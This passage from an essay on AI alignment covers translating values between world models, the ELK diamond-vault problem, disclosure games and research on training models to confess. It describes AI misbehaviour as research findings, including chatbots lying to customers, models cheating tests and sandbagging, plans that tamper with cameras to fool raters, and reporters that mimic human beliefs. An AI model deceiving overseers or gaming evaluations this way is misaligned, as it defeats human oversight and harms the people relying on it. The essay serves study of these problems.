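| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the right end is intuitive. The half point for the middle cell is more arbitrary. The charger might be in the new second cell or in the middle cell, and the two models don't determine which. The 50% comes only from the symmetry of the corridor.

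Even the right end involves a choice, because in the old corridor it was also three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, those two descriptions fit different cells. De Blanc admits that the agent should perhaps stand one step short of the end, though he considers this a stretch. The old utility function doesn't determine which description the programmer meant. The method favours the end because the agent's sensors distinguish it from the other cells.

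The search for φ adds more arbitrariness. The program started from random values and found several local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs, and a worse run could have given the agent different values. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for a human judge.

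A critic of the method pointed out that the translated values can be too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, then learns that each position consists of ten smaller ones. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, and the agent gains nothing by moving from 31 to 39. Another reader replied that φ gives probabilities, so it can change smoothly between positions. But the critic thought designers would have to supply a preference for smooth values along with the original utility function.

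### The pointers problem

De Blanc's two corridors are at least similar, but in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what happens when people value something that a better model doesn't contain. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts?

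Wentworth's argument starts from the fact that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they infer instead of observing directly. They care about trees and other people, not about the light hitting their eyes. Two claims about these values both seem true:

- People value the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it. Someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out.
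- What they value isn't defined in terms of a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

Given these claims, an AI that uses the person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own better model, the things the person values may not be defined in that model.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of the outcomes doesn't help, because the actions may not fit their model of the world either. Wentworth notes that a premodern thinker's model might have had no place for genetic engineering. An accurate message about it would have used words that the thinker couldn't connect to anything.

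This also affects the earlier accounting, which defines an outcome's value as what people would think of it if they fully understood it. People would have to learn new concepts to fully understand some outcomes, and they might then extend their old values in more than one reasonable way. A person who stops believing in ghosts could drop the wish or decide that it was really about respecting the dead. Until that person decides, the description error has no definite size, because nobody knows how the person would value the outcome if it were described perfectly.

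One reader of Wentworth's essay argued that how to carry values over in such cases depends on the person's own preferences, so no outside rule for matching models should settle it. That argument favours an external utility function over a fixed translation like de Blanc's, because the system could tell the judge that there are no ghosts and ask what the judge wants now. It would still have to explain the new model well enough for the judge to answer.

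Wentworth doesn't think every human concept is like "ghost". The concept "tree" corresponds to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and examining one tree gives you information about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern, because it is useful for prediction.

### The location of a diamond

The concept "diamond" is more like "tree" than "ghost", but it can still be hard to find in an unfamiliar model. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted video.

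They represent the predictor's knowledge as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor fills in the variables for the video so far and the proposed actions, calculates probabilities for all the others, and uses these to predict the rest of the video. The human judge has a separate network with different variables.

The human network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A program can easily translate between the two by going through the points until it finds the diamond, checking which of the human network's locations contains that point, and setting the human variable to match.

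If the predictor's variables recorded only atoms, the program would also have to recognize a diamond as a particular arrangement of carbon and tell it from a replica. Christiano and colleagues expect translation to become more complex as more layers, such as molecules, atoms and fields, separate the two networks. In the worst case, the network that predicts best has no variables like "diamond" or "robber".

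They don't think a mismatch about fundamental physics is very likely, though they find it a useful picture. An AI might instead predict society using alien principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal states aren't cleanly higher-level or lower-level than human concepts and might not look like concepts at all. They point to the language models of the time, whose workings were only partly recognizable.

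Checking a proposed translation might be easier than discovering the model it translates. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Discovering that code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but finding the part that corresponds to everyday life might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it. They aren't satisfied with this hope and want a procedure for recognizing the right match in any network. Even if a good match exists, training might produce a human simulator, which answers as a person who saw only the video would, instead of a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's model of the world.

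They also narrow the problem to concrete questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They argue that the answers may be enough to define an acceptable utility function. If so, an external judge would not need a translation for every human concept, and cases like ghosts would matter less.

### Evidence for shared concepts

Translation would be much easier if capable systems tended to develop the same concepts as people. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Natural Latents* (2025) that this already happens to a large extent. Babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that they have mostly identified the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret.

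Wentworth and Lorell then ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Suppose the water company takes two samples from opposite ends of a well-stirred tank. The toxin concentration in the tank has two properties:

- Redundancy: either sample alone is enough to work out the concentration.
- Mediation: once you know the concentration, one sample gives you no further information about the other.

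A variable with both properties is a "natural latent". Suppose the judge and the agent make the same predictions about the samples, and each has a variable that accounts for everything the samples have in common. If the judge's variable is a natural latent, it can be calculated from the agent's variable. Both samples contain the information about the concentration, and the agent's variable covers everything they share, so it must include that information.

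The reverse also holds. The agent could use either sample as its variable, so the judge can be sure of a translation only if its concept can be worked out from each sample alone. If the conditions hold approximately, so do the results.

This helps with concepts like toxin concentration, but it doesn't cover everything people value. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. For example, the missing friend's fate may leave no trace in anything that the judge and the agent both observe. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it in a large neural network.

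Some of the evidence that AI systems resemble one another comes from work on the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of 2024, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size had inflated some of this evidence. Models that use more numbers to represent each item can look similar by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs to choose from, so their best match tends to be higher by chance, as in the optimizer's curse.

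Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data to see what scores unrelated representations would get. They used 1,024 images with matching texts and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. One measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. The correction reduced the correlation between its score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances between items did not match more closely.

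*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each of two models with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links the networks share. Agreement on these links also held up after the correction and generally rose with model capacity. When linked items also had to be similar distances apart in both models, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened.

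On this evidence, more capable models increasingly agree on which things belong together, both locally and across the whole data set. That gives people some hope of locating a concept by labelling examples, as the weak Go player did with won positions. If the agent groups rivers full of dead fish together, the judge can label a few of them. But the score can rise while agreement is still far from complete, and nearby items can differ greatly in value. The judge needs to tell a real diamond from a convincing replica, even though the two may sit very close together in both models.

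Both papers also compare AI models with each other rather than with people. The models learned from photographs that people took and texts that people wrote, which may partly explain why they agree. If so, their agreement would be reassuring about an agent trained on similar material, but less so about one that learned about a river from sensor readings.

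## Refusing vague descriptions and rewarding accurate ones

Even if the agent and the judge both have the concept "fish", the judge learns about the fish only if the message mentions them. The breakpoint proposal was meant to solve this by letting the judge refuse to score some messages. A commenter suggested rewarding the describer for accuracy. Under both ideas the judge still depends on descriptions, but the system has more incentive to produce good ones.

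### Refusing to score

Under the amended proposal, the judge returns no number if they can't tell from a description whether the outcome would be good. The agent then has no utility for that outcome, so it has to offer a better description or a different plan. The judge can also refuse a description that is too long or complicated to understand.

In one example, an AI that makes paperclips asks about a future described as "The AI makes a ton of paperclips". The judge refuses to score it because the description leaves out whether Earth survives. To get a high score, the AI would also have to state that the world isn't destroyed, that the AI doesn't take over, that no creature is tortured anywhere in our Hubble sphere (a region of space billions of light years across), and that creatures in general are satisfied.

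In the reservoir example, this rule could separate copper from the harmless clay, which came with the same message. The judge would send both messages back and ask about the fish. If the describer answers truthfully, clay scores 9, copper scores −5, and the agent picks clay.

But the judge has to think to ask about fish. Suppose another chemical spares the fish but builds up in the soil of farms that draw water from the river. Its description passes a test that covers only water and fish, and a search will favour the chemical if protecting the soil would make the water less clear. The judge can add each newly discovered harm to the test, but the descriptions then get longer, and eventually he may have to refuse them for their length.

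The rule also doesn't check whether the answers are true. The judge would accept "The fish below the dam will be unharmed" even if it were false. Requiring a line about fish may even encourage made-up answers, as fixed formats seemed to do in Guo and colleagues' tests.

Even a true answer can mislead if the judge interprets it differently than the agent does. An AI that controls every power station under ordinary commercial contracts might not describe itself as having "taken over the world", and it might describe sedated people as "generally satisfied".

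An honest agent also could not satisfy the paperclip list. No agent knows what is happening to every creature within billions of light years, and some creatures on Earth will be tortured whether or not the paperclips are made. A truthful description of a harmless factory would therefore fail, while a false one could pass. It would be better to ask the agent what its plan would change and how likely each harm is.

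### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have studied when people reveal unfavourable information they could have withheld. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can be vague or leave things out, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Milgrom proves that the salesman will reveal everything relevant if the buyer can also detect when he is withholding something. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument.

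Suppose a plan has a hidden harm at one of five equally likely levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The agent can prove the true level or say nothing, and it wants the judge to think the harm is low. At first, the judge assumes that silence means average harm. He then revises that assumption as the agent responds:

| Levels at which the agent is silent | Harm the judge infers from silence | Levels at which the agent would now rather speak |
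|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | None |

By the end, silence reveals as much as a full report. Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without going through the rounds:

1. The salesman can always report everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would.
2. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average.
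3. An opinion that is never lower than the truth warrants, and is right on average, must be right every time.

Neither economist was writing about AI, so applying their result to an agent that describes outcomes is an inference. The result suggests that a judge who refuses to score descriptions that don't mention the fish could get the truth without guessing how suspicious to be. But an AI's forecasts often don't meet the proof's conditions.

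### When the agent may not know

Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". In 1985, Ronald Dye examined what happens when the sender may have no information and can't prove it.

Suppose the agent doesn't know the level of harm half the time. Silence could then come from an agent that doesn't know, in which case the harm is 2 on average, or from one that is hiding a level of 3 or 4. The judge's best estimate is

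(0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.4

An agent that knows the level is 2 or lower does better by proving it. At 3 or 4 it does better by staying silent, so the two worst levels remain hidden. If the agent lacked the information only 10% of the time, the judge would take silence to mean a harm of about 3.3, and only level 4 would remain hidden.

A judge faces the same uncertainty with the untested enzyme. If the message doesn't mention toxins, the agent may be hiding them or may never have considered them. A judge who always refuses to score such messages removes the benefit of hiding toxins, but he also turns down good plans that nobody has tested. The refusals at least give the agent a reason to run a tank test.

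### Too much to read, or nothing to check

A judge may also be unable to read everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a certain number of facts, and shows that in one equilibrium the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. The buyer knows that the missing facts are no better than the worst one he heard, but not how much worse they are. If a judge has time for only two findings, a plan with findings worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 looks the same as one with 9, 8, 2 and −5. This is a more precise form of the objection that no compact description can cover a whole predicted future, and it applies even when every sentence is true and verifiable.

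In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed claims that a sender can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. In a standard version of their model, the harm can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the judge's estimate to be lower than the truth. If the sender wants it 0.1 lower, the most informative messages that the judge can believe amount to "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". The judge then estimates the harm at 0.35 or 0.85. If the sender wants it lower by 0.25 or more, the judge learns nothing from the messages.

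In the extreme case, the describer tries to maximize its score regardless of the harm. If some sentence reliably lowered the judge's estimate of harm, the describer would use it for every plan, and a judge who understood this would ignore it.

"The fish will live" is this kind of claim, because nobody can check it before the copper goes into the water. The judge could instead ask for evidence he can check now, such as a tank test or a comparison of the planned dose with the dose known to kill fish. Refusing to score assurances without evidence would bring the situation closer to Milgrom's, at least for harms that a test can reveal in advance.

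### Paying the describer for accuracy

Another approach is to stop the describer from benefiting when a plan gets a high score. The commenter on the breakpoint proposal imagined a describer called "make_readable" and a person who reports how happy he is each day. The describer's reward would depend only on how closely the judge's score before the plan matched the person's happiness afterwards. He gave no formula, but one possibility is

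reward = −(S − H)²

where S is the score beforehand and H is the reported happiness, on the same scale. If the copper message omits the fish, S is 9. Once the company finds the dead fish, H is −5 and the describer's reward is −196. If the message had mentioned the fish, S would have been −5 and the reward would have been 0, the highest possible. The describer would also learn to tone down its moving account of raking, which scored 10 for an outcome worth 1.

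However, this rewards matching numbers, which is not quite the same as telling the truth. A false message saying that copper would flood a village might also score −5 and earn the full reward. When the describer accurately reports the agent's mistaken forecast about the enzyme, S is 8, H is −2 and the describer's reward is −100. It could earn a higher reward by making every untested chemical sound worse than the agent predicts. The scores might then be more accurate, but the judge would no longer be reading the agent's forecast.

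The commenter doubted that his idea would work for harms that are delayed or never discovered. Suppose the company treats a few test reservoirs with copper regardless of the score, and nobody visits the rivers below them. People see clear water and report a happiness of 9. A describer that mentioned the dead fish would get a reward of −196, and one that left them out would get 0. The scheme would train the describer to leave out harms that nobody will find.

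He also worried about wireheading, which here means manipulating the person's happiness directly. If a plan involves secretly drugging the water company's staff and the message is that the summer will be delightful, the score and the reported happiness could both be 10.

The reward also requires comparing the score with a result, and only plans that someone carries out have results. If an honest message about copper scores −5, the company doesn't use copper and never tests the message. It also never discovers that a misleading message made clay sound dangerous, because it doesn't use the clay. It discovers that a plan was overrated only after carrying it out and causing the damage. The company could carry out some low-scoring plans at random to check their scores, which might be acceptable for raking the shore but not for poisoning a river.

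### Feedback after simulated consequences

Simulation can provide feedback without causing real harm. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that when people rate advice immediately, they are partly rating their expectations of what will happen, and the advice can make those expectations too optimistic. The RLHS method simulates what the person does next and the results, then collects a rating.

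The researchers tested it with shopping chatbots. A chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer needed a certain feature, such as an 8K television screen, and could buy one product or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers, the consequences and the ratings. The customer's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

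Training a small chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K screens, when none did. Training it instead on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase turned out raised both satisfaction and true utility.

They then had 200 people try one of two versions of a different small chatbot:

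| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two versions about equally until they found out what they had bought. The effects of training on shopping also carried over to other subjects. On a standard test of hallucination (made-up information), the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the model trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.50.

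Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive people, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. This is a good argument about how an agent describes plans, but a planner also chooses which plans to propose. If the simulation leaves out algal toxins, the enzyme will appear to work even if the agent describes it honestly, and the search will favour it.

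The evaluator also needs a description of the simulated consequences. One sentence about the screen is enough for a television, but a description of a simulated year in a river could leave out the fish again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with many stages will need more adaptive simulation.

In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot had talked someone out of buying a suitable television, the later rating couldn't reflect that. A simulation could show what would have happened if the person had bought it, or if the water company had adopted a plan it rejected. But the describer's reward would then depend on whether its message matched the simulation, which might be wrong about the river.

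### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to have a model report on its own answer and reward that report only for honesty. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed them, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this "confession" for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for cheating and get an additional reward for admitting it.

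OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

The confession judge can make mistakes, so the model could in principle try to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why honesty might still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then gives it a higher expected reward. When it writes its confession, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but it can easily show how it cheated. If an honest confession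 convinces the judge more than 50% of the time, the model does better by telling the truth.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at detecting wrong answers, but the model confessed to them more often, eventually almost every time.

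Barak and colleagues found that, with a somewhat improved version of the training, a model that had misbehaved became more likely to admit that it had failed an objective as a result, instead of just saying it was unsure. One exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment.

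It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. A critic pointed out that GPT-5 Thinking already confessed well before the training, and that the tests may have given it little reason to lie in its confessions. The OpenAI researchers checked the untrained model's mistakes and found no deliberate omissions either. The training may mostly have made the reports more thorough, although the researchers didn't rule out a gain in honesty. In a small reproduction with an 8-billion-parameter model, honesty persisted under moderate pressure to look compliant, but nearly disappeared when the instructions told the model always to claim full compliance.

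### Training models to admit what they are hiding

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested a model that did have a reason to lie. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. They then gave the model long tasks with a goal it was told to keep confidential, such as getting a student's email address.

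When asked whether it had hidden goals, the original model always denied having any. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted its secret goal when it had one, and rarely confessed to one it didn't have. On F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the original model scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret goal, depending on the task.

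However, this training also taught the model to give wrong answers. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained with the original recipe got 43% of them wrong, and a new version trained with supplied wrong answers got 48% wrong. GPT-4.1 itself got 9% wrong when retested.

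Chaurasia and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on mistakes that the model had made itself. The error rate was then only 11%, but the honesty no longer carried over well to other situations. They gave models right or wrong answers to defend, told them to conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answers were true. The model trained on supplied wrong answers confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with only 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes.

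Another way to protect the main model is to train the honest reporter separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main answers worse. But when researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried alternate honest personalities, these did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

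### False and redundant confessions

A model can also confess to things it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions about four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including making up citations. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of the questions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no implanted quirk invented specific bad goals for itself, whose details depended largely on the question. Confession rates for models trained to imitate ones with hidden quirks also varied greatly with the question's wording.

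If a describer learned to admit to omissions it hadn't made, it might warn about dead fish for the clay plan as well as the copper plan. The judge then couldn't tell the plans apart, just as it couldn't when neither message mentioned fish.

A second report can also repeat the first. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a model that was prompted for a self-report and gave it in the same reply as its answer. The self-report mirrored the answer, but this was a single case study, and the model had no special training in producing such reports.

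### From confessions to forecasts

Confessions might help a describer too. After the describer writes its message about copper, the system could ask, "What does the agent predict that this message leaves out?" It would reward the reply for honesty, regardless of the plan's score. The describer could also answer for rejected plans, because no one has to carry out a plan first.

OpenAI's method, however, is easier to apply to past actions than to predictions. A model that cheated on a programming task can cite the line of code that fooled the tests, which the judge can check. If a describer reports that the agent predicts dead fish, its only evidence is the agent's forecast, which may be in a form that people can't read. The false description "The agent predicts no harm to the fish" may then be just as convincing as the truth, so feedback on answers alone can't guarantee honesty.

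The question's usefulness also depends on who writes it. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might honestly answer everything people ask and still not mention a problem they didn't know to ask about. An open question about omissions is better than one about fish, but the describer still has to decide which of thousands of predicted changes the judge would want to know.

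## Reading what the agent knows instead of what it says

A describer can deny that the copper would kill any fish, and nobody can prove it wrong before the copper goes into the water. But if the agent predicts that fish will die, that information is somewhere in its forecast, and a method that read the forecast directly would give it to the judge without relying on the describer's honesty. Christiano and colleagues use the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the general problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including latent facts, which its world model may represent but people can't observe.

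### The SmartVault

Their main example is the diamond vault described earlier, which they call the SmartVault. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the vault's machinery, so an AI does it:

1. The predictor forecasts the camera footage for a possible sequence of actions.
2. People rate how good some of these forecasts look.
3. A model learns to predict the ratings.
4. A search tries many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

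This is an external utility function whose descriptions are always videos. The model in step 3 does the job of the fast function in the breakpoint proposal. No describer chooses what to leave out, but the video shows only what reaches the camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the predictor can forecast the footage perfectly and people will give the footage the highest score.

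Numbers that Christiano and colleagues use for another purpose illustrate why a search would find such plans. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of corrupting the camera feed so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which raises the chance of a corrupted feed to 49%. The diamond then looks safe 50% of the time instead of 2%, although it is no safer than before. A search for reassuring footage will therefore select the sequences that corrupt the feed.

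The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated plan might fool those too, and he would be competing with his own security system. He could also reject every plan that people can't understand, but Christiano and colleagues think that AI systems without this restriction might work much better and that somebody would then build them.

The raters would prefer to ask the predictor. To forecast what a hacked camera will show, the predictor has to take the hacking into account, so its internal state must reflect the hacking in some way. If the raters could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer implied by that state, they would give the plan a low rating without having to understand how the thief did it.

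The same argument applies to any external utility function. The judge had to give copper and the harmless clay the same score because the messages describing them were identical. Before anyone acts, the agent's world model may be the only place that contains the hidden fact distinguishing two such plans, so the judge needs a way to extract it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could provide one, but it can't help if the model never contained the fact.

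### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

A reporter is a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train one is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy tampering with the camera. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The designers hope it will also answer correctly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

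Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | In the training data? | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
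|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a flawless fake feed | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't label correctly, so both get the same score in training. Which one the owner ends up with depends on which kind of program training finds more easily.

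The human simulator may well be easier to find. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they explain the changing counts with a few kinds of object that flicker or move. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern size. A human simulator needs only the rules people use for the objects, which grow more slowly. With large enough patterns, a training process that favours short programs will select the simulator.

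A single human mistake also favours the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos correctly except for one well-made fake. The direct translator's answer doesn't match that label, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels.

Christiano and colleagues consider this problem more manageable than the tie. If training already favored the translator, a few labeling errors wouldn't change the result. Engineers could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong, or have another AI point out why a label might be mistaken. They could also find and recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing cases. None of this would help if training favored the simulator even with perfect labels.

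### A penalty for sudden changes of answer

Engineers could try to break the tie by adding a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center, which introduced the SmartVault example, held a contest for such ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples the center had listed so far, but it didn't have to solve the problem.

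One winning proposal would penalize a reporter for giving very different answers when two internal states of the predictor are very similar. Imagine a thief who hides his theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the camera and the footage looks normal. The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says the diamond is safe, although the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical.

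The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "The diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word but describe opposite situations. A direct translator, which reports honestly, has to change its answer when that word appears, so it would be penalized. Engineers could ask for a predictor with a smoother internal state, but one may not exist, because the world itself can change abruptly. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later.

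Other contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a dishonest reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary a great deal without being more accurate.

Another idea was to train the reporter on the answers of increasingly careful judges and hope that it extrapolates to a perfect one. It might instead learn to imitate a judge slightly better than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. The center also considered labelling each answer with the judge's level of care, but it expected the model to behave badly when asked for a level that never occurred in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, training a model under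 oversight of varying quality and then trying to draw out its idea of an ideal evaluator in deployment. The same counterexample would apply, though experiments would have to show whether real language models behave this way.

These arguments are all about predictors that might exist. The center's researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case where it fails, however unlikely. A method that loses this game could still work on the networks that engineers train, but a developer who relied on it would need evidence that it does.

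### From narrow questions to a utility function

Even a perfect direct translator would only answer questions, and the agent needs a number for each outcome. Christiano and colleagues don't expect reliable answers if the judge asks, "How good would this be?", and they stick to "narrow" questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is still there.

Their main use for such questions is to check why an outcome looks good. If people look healthy and happy on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors or machines, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. The reporter only has to indicate that the ordinary explanation is false, without explaining what happened instead. Suppose someone asks Bob for the capital of France and a device in his brain makes him say "Paris".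 The reporter must not attribute his answer to what he learned at school.

Christiano and colleagues then sketch how such answers could define a utility function:

1. A person uses narrow questions to compare the people she might be tomorrow under the AI's different plans. In one, she has eaten and is unhurt. In another, she has missed a meal.
2. She chooses the one she would most trust to make the next decision. She can also choose somebody else.
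3. The AI predicts whom that person would choose after asking the same kind of questions, and so on for many rounds.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like most.

At each step, the person judges only what happens over a short period. Questions such as whether an alien form of life matters morally are left to later people in the chain, who have had longer to think. The AI couldn't predict their conclusions in detail, but it could still keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they had decided what they wanted. Under the proposal, people also judge possible worlds from outside them, so the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a bad world easy to please.

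This assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, that the people in the chain are reasonable, and that the AI can predict, at least roughly, what they would say. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could accumulate from one person to the next, but point out that people who shape their own futures without AI already run this risk.

Manipulation is harder to deal with because each day can look normal on its own. Suppose a ten-second advertisement is so cleverly designed that five years later the viewer devotes her life to making paperclips. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal the manipulation. The proposed answer is to consider all the other advertisements she might just as well have seen. In nearly all those cases she ends up thinking that a world of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should give little weight to the exception.

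But unusual conditions aren't always suspicious. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, sanity would be the exception, and averaging over atmospheres would favour madness. The AI would also need a rule that favours the conditions people are used to. Christiano and colleagues present the scheme as an illustration of why narrow answers might be enough, not as a finished definition.

Others have disputed whether ELK would be enough to align an agent. The optimistic argument is that a model that predicts people very well must contain a lot of information about what they want, which engineers could extract, turn into a utility function and give to an agent. One difficulty is that "what people want" is far vaguer than the location of a diamond. Even a writer who set out this plan didn't expect it to work in that form.

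Another objection is that a correct utility function doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. Further training might correct such an agent, unless it behaved well until it could do irreversible damage. This objection applies to agents that learn how to act from rewards. It is weaker against a planner built to use whatever utility function it is given, unless the planner's search is itself a trained network.

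### Two impossibility theorems

The two reporters tie on one imagined training set. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask how far this result extends. They represent the agent's environment as a network of variables connected by cause and effect, with extra nodes for the agent's decision and reward. Each question names a variable, and the agent answers with a value for it.

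An answer is truthful if it is the variable's real value. It is honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

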